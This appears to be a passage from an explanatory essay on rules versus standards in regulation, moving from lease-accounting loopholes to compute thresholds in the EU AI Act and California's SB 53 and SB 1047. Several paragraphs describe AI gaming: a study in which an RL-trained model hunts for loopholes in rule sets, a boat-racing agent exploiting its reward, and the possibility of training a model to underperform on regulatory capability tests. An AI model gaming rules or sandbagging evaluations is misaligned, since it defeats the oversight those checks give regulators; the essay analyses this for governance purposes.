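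In a 2005 report, SEC staff described leases clustering just below the limits and an "industry" of lawyers, bankers, accountants and insurers that helped companies get whichever accounting treatment they wanted. Congress had ordered the report after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, which included the collapse of the energy company Enron. The staff examined the filings of 200 companies, the 100 largest and 100 chosen at random. They estimated that US-listed companies had committed to about $1.25 trillion of future payments under operating leases, none of it on their balance sheets.

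That figure is a poor measure of the scale of the avoidance, though people often quote it as one. It covers every operating lease with payments the company could not cancel, including ordinary rentals that nobody had designed around the threshold. It is also not discounted for interest. The staff calculated that, at 8 percent, ten equal annual payments would be worth about 67 percent of their total and five payments about 80 percent. Those percentages would put the present value at very roughly $0.8 trillion to $1 trillion. Over $1 trillion of the original estimate also comes from scaling up just $10.5 billion reported by the 100 randomly chosen companies.

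The tables in the lease section give the amounts owed but not how close each lease came to a limit, so the evidence for clustering is mostly the staff's experience of reviewing accounts. The staff were well placed to notice clustering, but they could not say what share of the $1.25 trillion came from leases designed to stay under the limits.

They thought critics would regard FAS 13 much more highly if it still applied to the kinds of lease that existed when the FASB wrote it. Diver's idea of congruence assumes that the cases a law has to fit stay the same. But companies kept changing their leases, so a rule that had fitted most of them in 1976 fitted them worse and worse.

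### Why the limits went

The SEC staff recommended that the FASB reconsider lease accounting, and predicted strong resistance from companies used to designing their leases and from the advisers who helped them. The FASB had already tried adding detail, issuing thirteen further pronouncements on leases by 1988.

According to *Leases to Be Recognized on Lessee Balance Sheets*, the FASB and its international counterpart took up lease accounting shortly after the staff report and worked on it for nearly a decade. The new requirements they issued in 2016 took effect in 2019. Lessees now record substantially all their leases on the balance sheet, whatever share of the asset's life or value a lease covers.

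The replacement is in some ways a simpler and broader rule than FAS 13. The two boards made it matter much less whether a lease was really a purchase, though they could have replaced the 75 and 90 percent limits with a vague test of that question. A company gains little by moving a lease from 90 to 89 percent if it has to record the lease either way.

Under the US requirements, a lease whose rent depends on use, such as a shop lease with rent set by sales, can still be kept off the balance sheet. Some companies have also switched from leasing assets to borrowing money to buy them. It took the boards more than forty years from the first version of the rule to remove the most obvious reason to design around it.

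### Auditors and finance chiefs

It is harder to say whether vaguer requirements would have stopped the manipulation, because companies can also abuse those by claiming that their preferred figure is a reasonable judgment. Researchers have studied both kinds of abuse as "earnings management", which means choosing transactions or accounting methods to reach a desired profit.

Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, surveyed 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms. The auditors described 515 occasions on which they believed a client had tried to manage its earnings. Managers tended to structure transactions around precise accounting requirements, and to attempt earnings management without such structuring when the requirements were imprecise. The auditors were less likely to demand a correction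 when an attempt followed this pattern.

So companies can abuse both precise and vague requirements. A company that has designed a lease to come in at 89 percent can show its auditor that it complied with a precise rule, and under a vague requirement it can say that the auditor merely disagrees with its judgment. The auditors were also more likely to demand changes from small clients, which gives some reason to doubt that outside checks will restrain large companies.

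Nelson and colleagues asked auditors only about manipulation they suspected, so the survey cannot show how often companies manipulated their accounts under each kind of requirement. Auditors could not describe the attempts they had missed, and they may have remembered the more dramatic ones better. The survey is good evidence of how abuse changes with the precision of a requirement, but weak evidence that either precise or imprecise requirements produce more of it.

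An experiment can hold the transaction fixed and change only the wording of the requirement. In Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, chief financial officers were less likely to report aggressively under a less precise requirement, and they agreed with one another more. The greater agreement is surprising because people usually defend precise rules as a way to produce consistency. The executives may have agreed on the substance of the transaction but differed over how far to exploit a precise limit.

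Agoglia and colleagues also varied the strength of the company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts. A strong committee restrained aggressive reporting under the precise requirement but made no difference under the vague one. Agoglia and colleagues explain their main result by arguing that executives worry about justifying their decisions to regulators, and that a decision is easier to justify when it stays within a clear limit.

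In *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, Hunter, Rose and colleagues point out that Agoglia and colleagues gave their executives only short-term reasons to raise profits. In their own later experiment, they gave a lease classification case to 135 experienced preparers of accounts, more than half of them chief financial officers, and varied whether the requirement was precise or vague and whether incentives were short-term or long-term. With short-term incentives, the precise requirement again led to more aggressive reporting. With long-term incentives the result reversed, and the precise requirement led preparers to report lower current profits than the vague one did.

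Lower reported profits are not necessarily more accurate, since companies can also manage earnings downwards. But the reversal means that predicting the effect of precision requires knowing what the decision-makers stand to gain. The results of Agoglia and colleagues may be the better guide to a developer racing to release a model before its rivals, because its incentives are short-term. A developer worried mainly about its reputation over the next decade may behave differently.

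All these experiments measure what people say they would do in a hypothetical case, and executives who expect a regulator to second-guess them may care more about a real balance sheet. Leases are also unusually easy to redesign, sometimes by changing a number in a contract. An AI developer can change how much compute it uses, which matters for thresholds that decide who is covered. It cannot so easily change whether its model helps someone make a weapon, though it might change the test that measures this. The lesson from leases is therefore strongest for laws that depend on something a company can easily change without giving up what it wants.

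### A standard laid over the rules

Tax lawyers have long dealt with this problem, and one of their remedies is to combine a broad standard with detailed rules. David Weisbach, the tax scholar who worked on the bank-capital model with Kotowski and Zeckhauser, has defended this approach. Kaplow's point about frequency is already a reason to leave rare transactions to a standard, and Weisbach adds another. If a tax rule treats a rare transaction too generously, taxpayers will start using that transaction and it will no longer be rare. Lawmakers who rely on rules alone therefore have to cover unusual transactions in advance, which makes the rules ever longer.

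An anti-abuse standard lets rule-makers deal with unusual cases as they arise. The detailed rules still apply to ordinary transactions, but a court or tax authority may disregard an arrangement that complies with the wording of the rules and mainly serves to defeat their purpose. Many countries have general provisions of this kind in their tax laws.

An anti-abuse standard could have relied on the purpose FAS 13 already stated. An official applying the standard to the seven-year lease could ask why the parties had shortened it, whether the supplier really carried the extra risk, and whether substantially all the benefits and risks of ownership had passed to the customer anyway. An earlier draft with an eight-year term would be evidence that the parties had shortened the lease to avoid the threshold.

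Whether this deters the company depends on how likely it is to lose. Let S be the value to the company of keeping the lease off its balance sheet, d the cost of designing the lease, q the chance that the authority disregards the design, and F the penalty if it does. The design is worthwhile only if

(1 − q)S − qF > d,

which means that q must be below (S − d)/(S + F). If S is $100,000, d is $20,000 and F is $200,000, the company will design around the rule unless it thinks the authority has at least about a 27 percent chance of catching it. Without the anti-abuse standard, q is zero and the design always pays.

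The cost falls on companies that are doing nothing wrong. Another customer may have wanted a seven-year lease all along, perhaps because it plans to close the factory then, and its contract could be identical. If it faces a 5 percent chance of an official mistaking its motives, its expected loss is $15,000 before legal fees. This uncertainty, which a rule was meant to remove, may lead it to choose a worse lease to avoid suspicion.

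Lawmakers can make an anti-abuse standard less burdensome by limiting it to arrangements whose main purpose is avoidance, listing ordinary arrangements that are safe, or letting companies ask for a ruling in advance. The UK and the EU also require disclosure of certain tax schemes, which gives officials a chance to respond before a scheme spreads. Advance rulings would be easier to provide for a dozen frontier developers than for millions of taxpayers. But an anti-abuse standard still works only if the underlying rule's purpose is clear enough for people to recognise abuse, and "limit catastrophic risk" is harder to apply than "record purchases as purchases".

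The SEC staff instead wanted accounting requirements that stated their objectives and relied less on numerical limits, which would make purpose part of the ordinary test. Under an anti-abuse standard, the limits stay in place and officials consider their purpose only when someone exploits them. This should preserve more certainty in ordinary cases, if officials use the standard sparingly.

### Can a language model find the loopholes?

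Designing around a rule used to take expensive advisers. If AI can do their work, more companies will be able to look for loopholes, including in rules that were never worth paying a lawyer to examine.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model would find loopholes without being asked to. They started with 32 real sets of rules, including airline ticket conditions and US drug-patent law, in which people had found loopholes that the authorities later acted to close. They removed the later amendments, gave the older rules to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, and asked it to write plans that would score as many points as possible under the rules. In the airline case, a traveller earned points for arriving cheaply and lost them for penalties.

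A second model, Gemini-3-flash, simulated the results of each plan and scored them. Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch and added it to the rules for the next round. Each case ran for ten rounds of six plans. At the end, Gemini judged which of the real amendments the plans had anticipated.

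On average, the trained model's plans matched 61.25 percent of them. But Liu and colleagues also took sixty plans from the untrained model in a single batch, with no patches, and these matched 53.75 percent, so training added 7.5 percentage points. Four other open models matched between 46 and 52 percent after the same training.

One possible explanation is that the model had read about the loopholes, which were public knowledge. Liu and colleagues also invented 20 cases with planted loopholes and rewrote each in a fictional world, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance. The untrained model matched 60.6 percent of the patches in the fictional cases, so it did not need to recognise a real institution. The trained model matched fewer, at 52.1 percent. The planted loopholes may have been easier to find than gaps in real law, so these results only partly rule out memory as the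 explanation.

A plan can also match a patch without being a workable scheme. Human reviewers agreed with Gemini's verdict on 93 of 100 pairs of plans and patches, although the first two reviewers agreed with each other on only 83. In the airline case, a single paragraph matched nine of the ten amendments. It suggested "hidden city" tickets, in which a traveller books a cheaper flight to a more distant city and gets off at the connection, but also travelling with hand luggage and comparing fuel surcharges. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may give too much credit to broad plans. The 61.25 percent is best read as the share of known weak points that the model touched on.

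The model's response to patches resembles the history of leasing more closely. Liu and colleagues extended five of the cases to 100 rounds, and the model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each. Scores mostly peaked early, but later plans often kept the same basic trick while following the wording of the patches more closely. Many patches had addressed how a plan looked but not why it worked. Multiplying the penalties by up to twenty delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found, probably because a plan that follows the wording of the rules seldom incurs a penalty.

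By the last round, the patches had cut the pass rate to zero in four of the five cases, which suggests that a long enough list of constraints can make new loopholes hard to find. But those lists contained between 12 and 58 constraints, and people trying to comply honestly would have to follow them all.

Liu and colleagues suggest that lawmakers use the same tools to search a draft law for loopholes before it takes effect, with human experts checking the results. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a related system that turns tax law into formal rules and simulates how people might exploit them. It exposed a loophole in a worked example, but the language models of the time could not translate the law into formal rules well enough. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) describes planting new flaws in existing legislation, so that a model cannot pass the test from memory. Lawyers spent three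 to ten hours on each flaw, and in one case small changes to the definitions greatly narrowed the duties in the rest of the law.

A frontier developer would probably still have an advantage over lawmakers. Liu and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models, which should be better at this than Qwen, and a developer can use its newest model before anyone else. It can also keep its plans private, while lawmakers have to publish theirs.

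In the lease example, AI would reduce d, the cost of the design. If the $20,000 fell to almost nothing, companies facing only a rule would redesign leases to save even a few hundred dollars. Under the anti-abuse standard, the chance of being caught needed to deter a company would rise only from 27 to 33 percent, because the penalty and the lost benefit are much larger than the design cost. The bigger problem would be keeping the chance that high if thousands of companies produced new schemes at once. Frontier AI has few enough developers that a well-staffed agency could examine each scheme, as long as it learned of them.

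## The compute threshold that decides who is covered

Laws on frontier AI start with a numerical threshold, much as lease accounting did. They impose duties only on companies that have trained a model with more than a certain amount of compute, so a badly chosen threshold puts even well-drafted duties on the wrong companies.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Developers have to decide how to secure a model before and during training, when they cannot yet examine what the finished model will be able to do. A law could address legislators' worry about dangerous abilities by covering "models capable of causing severe harm" and letting a regulator decide later which ones those were. But developers might then have to make their security decisions without knowing whether the law covered the model.

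A developer can calculate a training run's compute in advance. Suppose it books 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip averages 10^15 operations a second. The run will use about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, passing the European Union's threshold of 10^25 on the sixth day and California's threshold of 10^26 on the fifty-eighth.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), give further reasons for using compute. Outsiders can check the figure, since cloud companies already bill their customers by chip-hours. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. More compute also generally produces a better model. Technical measures of error improve smoothly with compute, but particular abilities improve much less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and then versions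 trained with about 2 × 10^22 operations suddenly did far better than chance. Pistillo and colleagues therefore recommend using the threshold only as a filter, to pick out models for a closer look.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, are more sceptical. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants, and these uses have little in common beyond the model's technical properties. Lawmakers who regulate the model end up using compute because it is easy to define and measure, although it is often a poor guide to harm. This objection is strongest for harms such as biased hiring, which depend on how an employer uses the model. It is weaker for weapons, because a model that can help design a pathogen brings that ability to every product built on it.

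### The tests in the texts

The EU AI Act keeps its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, these include any model with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used roughly twice that amount.

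A company has two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model crosses the compute threshold, or after it learns that the model will. Article 52 allows it to argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company bears the burden of proof and should supply evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. It cannot rely on safeguards it has built or plans to build, because the Commission regards those as ways of managing a risk the model still poses. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument.

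The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the data, and the compute. A company may ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons.

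The EU test is therefore a presumptive rule with a standard behind it, because officials can cover a model below the compute threshold or exempt one above it, depending on whether it is among the most advanced. The European Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so as stronger models appear, a company just over the threshold should find the presumption easier to rebut, even if the threshold stays the same.

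A lower compute threshold helps decide whether a model counts as "general-purpose". In its guidelines, the European Commission uses 10^23 operations together with the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. It calls this criterion indicative and allows exceptions both ways. For example, a model that used 10^24 operations but can only transcribe speech falls outside the class. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

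California's SB 53 has no such exceptions. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained one or started to. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This is a rule, because a company can look up both numbers and can't argue its way in or out of coverage. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two numbers, after amendments replaced a test based on compute spending.

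| Text | Training compute | Other conditions | Exceptions | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | More than 10^25 | None | Company may rebut; Commission may designate models below the line | Presumptive rule with a standard behind it |
| EU guidelines: general-purpose model | More than 10^23 | Generates language, or images or video from text | Models that are clearly more or less general than the number suggests | Presumptive rule |
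| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500m for the heavier duties | None | Rule |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10^26 | Compute cost above $100m | None | Rule |
| President Biden's 2023 order (revoked in 2025) | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | None, though the Commerce Department could redefine the class | Rule |

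### Fine-tuned and modified models

After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and they may do so many times. A law has to specify whether each version is a new model and whose computing operations count toward the threshold.

The EU Act's threshold applies to the total compute a developer uses to improve a model before release, including compute for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The European Commission treats everything a developer does after starting the main training run as work on the same model, even after release, so a developer cannot reset the count by renaming a later version.

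A company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties under the European Commission's test if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects this threshold to exclude most fine-tuning, and it limits the documents that a company above the threshold must keep to information about its own changes.

The relative test lets a company use a lot of compute to modify a very large model without becoming responsible for it. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, a company could use 1.5 × 10^25 to modify it without reaching the one-third line, although a new model trained with that much compute would fall under the Act's presumption. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission sets the line at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The same work then makes the company responsible,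 so it can have more duties because it knows less about the model. The Commission can correct such results because the one-third line is only an indication of whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk.

A third is also a lot of compute for a modification. According to Pistillo and colleagues, methods that developers apply after the main training run can improve a model as much as training it with five to thirty times the compute would, while using far less compute.

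SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run together with that used in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. But it covers only a company that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold, so a start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model is unlikely to become a frontier developer. The vetoed SB 1047 had a separate threshold for such models. It would have covered a model derived from a covered one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

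### What the threshold saves, and what its errors cost

Many more companies have to work out whether they are covered than end up with duties. For this question, n in Kaplow's inequality includes every developer that might be covered. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that when the Commission published its guidelines, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models above the 10^23 line and 126 that might be.

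If the law covered "models capable of causing severe harm" and developers needed advice on 100 models, at the $0.5 million each assumed earlier, they would spend $50 million to learn whether they had any duties. Writing a compute threshold twice would cost less than that, even if each version cost $20 million, as the list of tests did in the earlier example. In practice each version should cost much less, because changing one figure takes less research than choosing a set of tests.

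The EU's exceptions add costs only when companies use them. If five developers contested the presumption and each dispute cost the two sides a combined $2 million, the total would rise by $10 million, and the presumptive rule would still cost $20 million less than the standard.

The inequality assumes, however, that the rule and the standard cover the same models, and a compute threshold will not cover exactly the dangerous ones. Suppose complying costs $2 million for each harmless model the law covers by mistake, and each dangerous model it misses adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion accident, an expected loss of $10 million. Missing one dangerous model then costs as much as wrongly covering five harmless ones.

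Lawmakers who accept figures like these should set the threshold low and let companies argue for exemptions, which is closer to the EU's design than to California's. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on regulating frontier AI, describe the same choice between covering many models and exempting some, and starting from a very high compute threshold with extra criteria that bring more models in. California has the high threshold without the extra criteria. One defence of California's approach is that officials have to judge exemptions, and a state might not have officials who can.

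### Proxies that stop working

A compute threshold is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what lawmakers care about. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock use an idea from AI safety research to explain how proxies fail. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and used points as a proxy for winning, assuming that the program would collect them by finishing the course. Instead, the program drove in circles, picking up the same bonuses repeatedly while crashing into other boats.

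Laws fail in the same way when their terms no longer serve their purpose. Sometimes the term was a bad proxy from the start. In 2011 Nevada regulated self-driving cars but defined them so broadly that the law also covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. Winter and Bullock think such mistakes are especially likely with AI, because even the people who build the models do not fully understand how they work.

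Other proxies fit well at first and are then overtaken by new technology. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", defined by how many operations they could perform per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit from 195 million in 1991 to 1.5 billion in 1994, 7 billion in 1996 and 12.3 billion in 1999, and then three times in 2000, to 85 billion. By then buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine could work. The measure stayed in force until 2006, and Winter and Bullock count nearly seven years in which it had no significant relation to its purpose.

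Rules can also fail because people look for loopholes. A 1967 treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then built missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, which was technically allowed. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips useful for training AI. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions there until the department restricted those too a year later.

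These cases call for different remedies. An anti-abuse standard like those in tax law might have caught the redesigned chips, but it would have done little to fix the supercomputer limit, because most buyers of faster ordinary computers were not trying to evade anything.

### How compute and ability have come apart

Winter and Bullock expect compute thresholds to become both over- and under-inclusive soon after lawmakers adopt them. Falling compute prices push more models over the threshold, while better methods make models below it more capable.

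The growing number of models above the thresholds shows over-inclusion most clearly. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's 10^25 line. It forecast that about ten would exceed California's 10^26 line by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Pistillo and colleagues, writing earlier, knew of no model above 10^26. The counts are estimates because many developers do not publish their figures, and the forecast is only as reliable as the spending plans it is based on. If it holds, a threshold that covered a few exceptional models when legislators first proposed it would cover many ordinary ones within a few years.

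Under-inclusion is harder to count because someone has to judge which models below the threshold are dangerous. GPT-5 is the clearest example. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that it could improve a smaller model more cheaply by training it further after the main run. A threshold set between the two would have covered the older, weaker model and missed the newer one. The pair shows that compute is not a reliable way to rank models, even from the same company. It does not show that compute and ability are no longer linked, since Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

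Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Pistillo and colleagues cite research which found that improved algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate has held since the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a developer could now use about 1.4 × 10^24 operations to match a model trained with 10^25 operations at that time.

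Distillation weakens the link between compute and ability even more. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The European Commission partly addresses this by treating a developer's own distilled versions as the same model. But a rival that trains its own small model on the answers counts only its own compute. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it first passed, in 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million.

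Users and developers can also use more compute when they run a model, for example by having it reason at length, or by asking the same question many times and keeping the best answer. A model that solves a hard problem on one attempt in ten has an 88 percent chance of solving it at least once in twenty independent attempts, though this helps only someone who can recognise the right answer. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a developer could therefore train with less compute and make up the difference when the model is run. Neither the EU's threshold nor California's counts the compute used to run a model. Counting it would be difficult, because developers rarely publish the figures and the same model may use very different amounts for different customers.

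Some dangerous models need little compute by any measure. Pistillo and colleagues describe how researchers redirected MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands, including known chemical weapons agents. For this reason, President Biden's order set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, although an inspector would have struggled to check how much of a model's data was biological.

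### Avoided or outgrown?

Companies have an incentive to stay below a compute threshold, and Toner and Fist predicted that strict duties would lead developers to find "creative ways" of counting compute. They compared this to the US requirement that banks report transactions above $10,000, which has led people to split large payments into smaller ones. Pistillo and colleagues add that there is no industry standard for measuring compute, which leaves developers some choice about what to include, but the EU requires a company to report its estimate to two significant figures and describe its method.

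There is little evidence so far that developers have done this. GPT-5 does not seem to be an example. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, the federal order that used 10^26 had been revoked for months and California's governor had not yet signed SB 53. The EU's lower threshold had just begun to apply, but GPT-4 had already exceeded it by a factor of two. Training a smaller model would have brought OpenAI almost no legal benefit, and Epoch AI's commercial explanation is enough to account for the choice.

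Leading developers would seldom find it worthwhile to stay under the threshold, because their models would be weaker. A company training a model with 4 × 10^26 operations would have to cut its compute by three-quarters to get under California's threshold. Even then, it would remain a frontier developer because of the models it had already trained.

A smaller developer near the threshold has more reason to avoid it. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 could escape the EU's presumption by cutting the run by about a tenth, probably with little loss of quality. If this were common, models would cluster just below 10^25, as leases clustered just below 90 percent. Researchers cannot yet check for this reliably because they have to estimate many models' compute from the outside, with margins of error wider than the cluster would be. The evidence points more to technology outgrowing thresholds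 than to developers avoiding them, but it comes mainly from the largest companies, which had the least reason to avoid them.

### Moving the number

The most common reply is to let someone update the threshold. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In the official text of July 2026, the threshold is 10^25, unchanged since the Act took effect. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update its thresholds. SB 53 only requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, which the legislature would then have to pass.

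Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. Article 51 gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. Better algorithms make a given ability possible with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper hardware brings more companies over it, which is a reason to raise it. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the advancing frontier of AI capability from models above a fixed level of risk. A law about the frontier needs a rising threshold, while a law about a fixed risk, such as a model's ability to help make a pathogen, needs a falling one.

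The EU Act defines the class it covers by the most advanced models, so its text implies raising the threshold as models advance. If a legislature has not stated its purpose, the official who updates the threshold has to choose one. Winter and Bullock recommend writing the purpose into the law, along with regular reviews of whether the compute proxy still serves it. They concede that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey in which US agencies were more likely to carry out reviews if the law set a definite interval, which is an argument for California's annual report.

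The other difficulty is the speed of changes to the threshold. The Commerce Department's second restriction on chips took effect less than a week after its announcement because the department waived the usual 30-day wait, but it came a year after the first. Fast changes also reduce predictability, which was the main reason for using a number. If the threshold fell to 5 × 10^25 operations, a developer that had planned a run of 9 × 10^25 could become covered halfway through, after it had settled how to secure the model. Applying a new number only to runs that start after the change would avoid this but add further delay.

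Some researchers propose a threshold that would adjust automatically by counting "effective compute", which corrects for better algorithms as an inflation index corrects for rising prices. If efficiency doubles every nine months, then after a year and a half a new run of 2.5 × 10^24 operations would count as 10^25. But Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to measure efficiency. The result would also depend on which task was used to measure it.

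### Testing the model or the company

A law could drop compute and cover any model that passes a test for dangerous abilities. Pistillo and colleagues agree that abilities are more closely tied to risk than compute is, but they list several reasons not to rely on tests alone. Evaluators may use different methods and reach different results. It is much easier for tests to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A developer learns the outcome only after it has paid for training. It could also train the model to do badly on the tests that trigger regulation. That would be like structuring a lease to stay just under the 90 percent limit.

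Tests are more useful as a second stage, for models that have already crossed a compute threshold. The EU's presumption works roughly this way, because a company contesting it has to produce evidence of what its model can do. For now, though, a company has to notify the European Commission only if its model crosses a compute threshold. A highly capable model below 10^25 floating-point operations would come under the systemic-risk duties only if officials or the scientific panel noticed it.

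Tests based on a company's revenue are harder to manipulate. Few firms would give up revenue to fall below $500 million, and counting affiliates prevents a company from splitting its sales among subsidiaries. But revenue is a poor proxy for danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and few paying customers could train the world's most capable model and still avoid SB 53's heavier duties. The figure also lags, because it comes from the previous calendar year.

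SB 53 uses revenue to choose the developers that owe the heavier duties, but it still uses compute to decide which of their models count as frontier models. If training GPT-5 took fewer than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would be a large frontier developer, but one of its leading models would fall outside the definition. California could presume that every later general-purpose model from a large frontier developer is a frontier model, unless the developer showed that it was much weaker than the models already covered. This presumption would apply to models like GPT-5 and to a developer's distilled versions of its own models, but not to a model that a small rival distilled from another company's.

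## A general duty of reasonable care: California's vetoed SB 1047

A compute threshold determines which developers a law covers, but the law must also define their obligations. One option is a general duty to take reasonable care, which negligence law already imposes on drivers, doctors and manufacturers. Korobkin calls such a duty close to a pure standard, because no fact automatically shows that someone was careful or careless. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed this duty on frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

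### The duty in the final bill

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from acts by a model with little human oversight that would be crimes if a person committed them. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere.

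SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a model. The protocol's protections, if they worked, had to be enough to meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, keep detailed records of its tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It would also have had to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures", which the bill did not define.

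A separate clause would have banned the release of a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. As worded, the ban depended on how dangerous the model was, so a company that tested carefully but missed something might still have violated it. A court might have limited the ban to risks the company could have known about, but the bill did not settle the point.

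To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have looked at four considerations, all "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risks.

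SB 1047's list of factors leaves open how much weight each one gets, a weakness Diver saw in such lists. Korobkin still thinks naming factors makes a standard slightly more like a rule. His example is a California court that named six features of contracts in which a business could not excuse itself from liability for its own negligence. A contract with none of the six was an easy case. SB 1047's factors would have produced few easy cases, because they are all matters of degree.

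The second factor would have been the easiest to predict, because the bill required each protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. Developers would in effect have written rules for themselves, and a court could have compared those rules with the company's records. Under the other three factors, the court would have considered whether the rules, and the work behind them, were good enough.

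The bill would have let the state's Attorney General sue for a breach of the duty of care. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the first penalty would have been at most $10 million, though the Attorney General could also have sought damages.

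### From assurance to care

Earlier versions of the bill set a stricter standard. According to a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), a protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and identify tests sufficient to give that assurance.

Opponents objected that nobody could prove a model safe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that the bill expressly defined reasonable assurance as less than full or practical certainty. The standard still required confidence in a result, whereas reasonable care concerns conduct. A developer that ran every known test might have taken reasonable care and still be unable to give much assurance, if the tests were poor at detecting dangerous abilities.

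The amendments of August 2024 replaced "assurance" with "care" throughout. Calvin, writing in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained that the change was made because models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm. Brookings expected it to reduce safety rigour but increase legal certainty, since courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years. But those cases contain almost nothing on how to test a frontier model.

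The same amendments moved enforcement later, largely as Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, had asked in a July letter. The company argued that the state should not enforce the content of safety protocols before any harm occurred, because best practice was still the subject of original research. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own policy and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. The company proposed that, after a catastrophe, the quality of the protocol should help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

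The legislature adopted that idea and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Brookings thought the limit significantly weakened the bill's protections. The limit also meant it would take longer for anyone to learn what the duty required.

### What a lawyer would have had to predict

Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its new model gives a novice some help in making a pathogen. The model's safeguards block most dangerous requests but not all. The company could spend three more months improving them, which would cost it $200 million in lost sales. It asks its lawyer whether reasonable care requires the delay.

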